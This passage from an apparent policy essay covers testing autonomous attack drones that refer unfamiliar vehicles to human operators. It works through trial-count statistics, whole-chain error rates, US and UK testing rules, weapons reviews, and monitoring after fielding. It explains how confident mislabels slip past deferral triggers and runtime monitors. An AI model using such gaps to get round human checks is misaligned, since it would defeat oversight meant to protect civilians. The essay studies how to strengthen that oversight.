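This is less work for the operators than it sounds, because they see only the cases the drone refers to them. If it refers all the surprises and 5 per cent of the rest, they receive about 1,800 cases. At two minutes each, that is 60 hours, which a few crews could do in a week. The testers can use recorded or simulated pictures for the ordinary vehicles and save the real ones for the surprises.

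The testers should spread those questions over shifts of normal length and let some arrive in bursts, as they did when the lights failed in San Francisco. They should also cut the radio in some randomly chosen trials, jam it halfway through a message in others, and deliver some approvals after the deadline. They should count it as a failure if the drone acts on a late approval, even if its trigger worked.

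For each kind of novelty, testers need to report at least three separate counts: missed deferrals, needless deferrals, and attacks on vehicles that the drone should have spared. An average over all kinds can hide frequent failures on one of them. If testers try ten kinds of vehicle 100 times each, and the drone flags nine kinds every time but misses 60 of the 100 plated bulldozers, its overall miss rate is only 6 per cent.

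### How many trials are enough?

If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out a miss rate if it would produce so good a result less than 5 per cent of the time. To find the highest rate they can't rule out, they solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. After 100 trials without a miss, the miss rate could still be about 3 per cent. Supporting a claim of "below 1 per cent" takes 299 trials without a miss, and "below 0.1 per cent" takes 2,995. If the testers decide beforehand to tolerate a miss or two, they need more trials.

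| Claim about the miss rate | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

A system that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. A drone with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, gets through 299 trials without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. With a true rate of 0.1 per cent, it passes 74 per cent of the time. A manufacturer that wants a high chance of passing has to build a drone with a miss rate far below the permitted one or run a longer test that allows some misses.

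A few trials will usually expose a bad system. Earlier calculations suggested that a typical detector might miss about 71 per cent of unfamiliar vehicles that resemble familiar ones. A drone with that detector would complete five trials without a miss only about once in 500 attempts. An army can therefore start with an afternoon's test on a few plated tractors, and run the expensive test only on a system that passes.

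Testing ten kinds of novelty at 299 trials each takes 2,990 trials. But if the drone missed every kind exactly 1 per cent of the time, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one kind passed by luck. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the testers need 528 trials without a miss for each kind. The same problem arises when a manufacturer fails the test and tries again, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The report should therefore count every attempt, including any the manufacturer calls rehearsals.

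### Three thousand frames and one bulldozer

The formulas assume that trials are independent, but video frames often aren't. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 3,000 pictures of a bulldozer in 100 seconds. If the software flags the first frame, it will probably flag most of the others, because they show the same steel plates from nearly the same angle. The testers have still tested only one vehicle, and one success rules out only miss rates above 95 per cent.

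A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a set of related pictures is worth:

effective trials = total pictures / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of pictures of each vehicle, and r is the correlation between results for the same vehicle, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 vehicles, 100 pictures of each and a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 pictures provide about as much information as 33 independent trials. More pictures of the same vehicles would barely raise that number, but adding another 30 vehicles would double it.

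Separate vehicles may not be independent either. If one welder armours all 299 tractors in the same style, the test measures how the drone responds to that welder's work. Randomly choosing the vehicle, place, weather and crew for each trial helps, but only within the pool the team assembled.

The bound also doesn't cover kinds of novelty that the team left out. The same formula would show that a drone that passed on 20 different kinds fails on no more than about 14 per cent of all kinds, but only if those 20 had been drawn at random from a complete list of everything that could appear on a battlefield. Nobody has such a list. The team chose kinds that it could imagine, and the developers probably imagined many of the same ones. The tests therefore give strong evidence about the kinds tested, such as plated tractors, but only weak evidence about others, such as ambulances covered in anti-drone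 netting.

### The whole chain

A high score for the trigger doesn't establish that the whole protocol works. Suppose the drone flags 90 per cent of the unfamiliar vehicles that its software takes for targets, the hold works in 99 per cent of those cases, and the operator is right about 80 per cent of the vehicles that reach him. All three steps succeed in

0.90 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.71

or about 71 per cent of cases. The 80 per cent has to be the operator's accuracy on referred vehicles, not on an ordinary mix. What the other 29 per cent mean depends on who is inside the vehicles.

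| What happens | Of 1,000 vehicles | If the vehicle is civilian | If it is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone doesn't flag it | 100 | Attacked | Attacked without a human check |
| The drone flags it but the hold fails | 9 | Attacked | Attacked without a human check |
| The operator answers wrongly | 178 | Attacked | Escapes |
| The operator answers correctly | 713 | Spared | Attacked after a delay |

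The drone attacks 287 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles, and the operator's mistakes cause more of these attacks than the trigger's. With a perfect trigger and a perfect hold, it would still attack 200. Requiring a second operator's approval could reduce the total to about 145 if the two operators' mistakes were unrelated, because both would wrongly approve only 4 per cent of the civilian vehicles they saw. The army would also miss more genuine targets, because both operators would correctly approve only 64 per cent of the military vehicles referred to them.

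Now suppose that jamming leaves 30 per cent of the questions unanswered. The share of cases in which every step succeeds falls from 71 to 50 per cent. If the drone breaks off when nobody answers, it attacks about 234 civilian vehicles instead of 287, because the operator has fewer chances to approve an attack by mistake. If it attacks when nobody answers, the number rises to about 501. The success rate is the same in both cases, so testers have to count deaths and delays separately.

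To keep attacks below 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, each of three equally reliable steps must work about 99.7 per cent of the time. Demonstrating this takes roughly 900 trials of each step without a failure, whereas testing the complete chain takes 299 trials without an attack. Each complete trial costs more, but complete trials can reveal failures that occur only when the parts work together, such as a software update that delays the message until the operator has almost no time left.

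*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies related to autonomous weapons and concluded that nobody can fully assure their reliability in operations, partly because subsystems interact unpredictably. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) similarly says of US military testing that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance. A novelty score is one such measure, so an excellent score may not mean that the system will perform well in operation.

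### What American and British testers must do

The closest official document to this design is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. It requires an independent set of test data, including "out-of-distribution samples", that testers withhold from the developers. Testers must have access to the training data, and their plans must describe how it relates to the test data. The manual lists enlarging the test set over time as an option.

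These are important parts of a good deferral test, but a weak test could still satisfy the wording. The independent set must have no "common instance" with the developers' data, so a new photograph of a familiar tank satisfies that rule. The manual separately requires unfamiliar examples, but it doesn't require testers to hold back whole types of vehicle. It suggests judging a test's adequacy partly by how much its data differ from the training data. If testers measured that difference using the drone's own representation, the plated bulldozer might count as another armoured carrier.

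The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. But it sets no minimum deferral rate or number of trials. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't yet cover the goal-seeking systems whose deferral is hardest to predict.

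The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during design, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is its companion for AI. The autonomy guidebook estimates that the weather, terrain, traffic, threats and friendly forces a system may meet could easily form billions to trillions of combinations. It recommends simulation that runs faster than real time to cover many of them. Simulation is useful for testing how a drone responds to a known object, such as a bulldozer, in many different conditions, but only if someone has included that object in the simulation.

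One of the guidebook's recommended methods, *runtime assurance*, resembles a doubt protocol. A simpler, deterministic program monitors the autonomous software and can force it into a safe state. The guidebook recommends this partly because it lets testers try risky behaviour safely. It also describes defining the boundary of safe behaviour, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge. The monitoring program can easily enforce a rule against flying over a village, but like any other trigger, it has difficulty catching a wrong label that the software assigned with high confidence.

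The guidebook also describes instruments inside the software that record what a system perceived and how it reached a decision, and that can highlight where it was uncertain. In a deferral test, these records could show whether the drone deferred because of the vehicle's unfamiliar shape or the hedge behind it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936* (2024), covers "reasonably expected inputs" that a system wasn't designed for. Developers have to define how the system should respond to them, such as when a drone encounters an unfamiliar vehicle, and then show that it does. The directive also requires greater confidence that a system meets its performance targets when the risk of failure is greater. This would justify requiring 2,995 trials for a weapon and 59 for a machine that sorts post.

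The phrase "reasonably expected" is difficult to apply. A developer could argue that nobody expected villagers to armour a bulldozer, which might be true before the first one appeared. Once one unit has reported an armoured bulldozer, every developer should expect another. The directive states that nobody can feasibly identify every input outside a design, and that no AI can be expected to be reliable outside the operating conditions it was designed for. It requires limits on the AI's behaviour in space, time or function.

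No public report seems to give a weapon's deferral rate on types of target its developers never saw, or results from testing the whole chain, including operators and jamming. Armies have reasons to keep such results secret, since an enemy who knew which disguises make the weapon defer could copy them. They could still publish the design of the test, the number of independent trials, and how many times the weapon failed to defer for each broad kind of novelty. Without at least that information, outsiders can't distinguish a carefully tested protocol from an untested one.

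### Weapons reviews and certification

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, and no international body checks the result. A single reliability score is nearly useless to the reviewing lawyer because whether a use is lawful can depend on the setting. Using a drone may be lawful in a desert tank battle but unlawful over farmland. The lawyer therefore needs separate error counts for each setting, with enough trials in each to show how uncertain the counts are.

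Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) argues more fully against the single score. A rifle that seldom jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who keeps the breech clean will have less trouble with it than a novice. A weapon's reliability therefore depends on the task, the place and the user. Wood also distinguishes unpredictable weapons from those that predictably produce bad results. An anti-radiation missile heads for the strongest radio source within its view and generally can't tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If it hits a civilian transmitter, Wood blames the people who fired it in the wrong place.

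For doubt protocols, this means that a result obtained with experienced operators doesn't carry over to new ones, even if the drone is identical. But user competence, which Wood emphasizes, helps less with novel conditions than with sand. A marine can see sand and clean the rifle, but an operator can't compensate when the drone labels a bulldozer a carrier without signalling doubt, because he has no reason to check.

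In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), M. L. Cummings, the engineer who studied Tomahawk supervisors, proposes replacing the demand for meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification" at two levels. First, people would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Second, manufacturers and the armed forces would have to prove, in objective and rigorous tests, that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than humans in similar circumstances. Manufacturers would also lose their protection under American law from liability for battlefield accidents.

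Cummings has a good reason to compare weapons with people, since a weapon that makes mistakes might still make fewer than the pilots it replaces. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. Cummings thought that Tomahawk missiles already met her standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, and that no system based on machine learning met it for moving ones. The second judgement was about the computer vision of 2019. Her more lasting objection is that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors in unforeseen conditions.

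To have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a weapon's 5 per cent error rate from a human rate of 10 per cent, testers need about 430 independent cases for each. The result also depends on which cases they choose. A drone could be much better than tired pilots at recognising tanks but much worse at recognising armoured bulldozers, and it would still pass on average if most of the cases were tanks. Since a doubt protocol combines a drone with an operator, the fair comparison is between that combination and the crew that the army would otherwise have used.

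The American guidebook describes a more gradual version, *task-based certification*. Testers certify a system for particular tasks and add others as evidence accumulates, much as an air force qualifies a pilot. An army could certify the drone to attack alone over open sea, require approval for every strike over farmland, and relax that rule only after the drone had passed a test with unfamiliar civilian vehicles. This gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for the test. Commanders would be most tempted to ignore the certificate when the fighting moved inland, and the scheme depends on them respecting it then.

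### After the weapon enters service

A test result applies only to the software version and conditions tested. The US directive on autonomous weapons, as reproduced in the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, requires monitoring to identify when changes in a weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests. Any change after initial operational testing must be checked to confirm that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The directive also calls for systems that armies can rapidly reprogram on new data. Both aims are reasonable, but each rapid update may change when the system defers, and a detector that worked with the old classifier may fail with the new one.

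Repeating the full test after every update would be slow. An army could first retest the drone automatically on all the old test vehicles, which takes hours and catches obvious faults. If the update changed the classifier, the sensors or the threshold, the army should then test the drone on a sample of vehicles it has not seen before letting it attack without approval again. Until that test is complete, the drone can fly with approval required for every strike. A new district, a change of season or a cut in the number of operators should also require a test on unseen vehicles, and approval for every strike until it is complete, even if the software hasn't changed.

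Monitoring can overlook missed deferrals, because they leave no question in the record. The simplest statistic, the share of vehicles that the drone refers, reveals only some changes. If the drone normally refers 5 per cent, the army should expect about 20 referrals from 400 vehicles. Either 35 or 5 referrals would be more than three standard deviations from that and worth investigating. But if villagers start driving plated bulldozers and the software confidently classifies the bulldozers as carriers, the referral rate may not change.

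To find those mistakes, people have to review cases in which the drone didn't ask. A random sample of 299 such decisions has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error if the true error rate is 1 per cent. The reviewers should not see the software's label first, because it could influence their judgment. A drone that destroys itself has to transmit its pictures before impact, and where jamming prevents this, a second drone may have to watch. An army that can do neither can't learn its missed-deferral rate from service, and should not treat a lack of complaints as a measure of that rate.

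The army needs a way to act quickly when reviewers find an error. The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to support automatic alerts and the ability to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. It also calls for timely detection of drift, a growing difference between the data a system encounters and the data it learned from. After one confirmed attack on an unfamiliar civilian vehicle, a safer mode for the drone could suspend independent attacks on everything with the same label until testers understand the cause.

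Some weapons may change without any update from their makers, by learning as they fight. Homeland Security News Wire notes that certification shows only that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at a particular time, so it means less as the system adapts. Lundgren and Wood go further, arguing that weapons which learn in real time and can alter their own programs almost certainly can't undergo the testing that armies need before fielding them. An army can avoid most of this difficulty by letting drones collect data in the field but installing what they learn only after a new test. The drones would adapt somewhat more slowly, which would help an enemy who changes his camouflage every week, but without the new test their rules for firing could change without anyone checking them.
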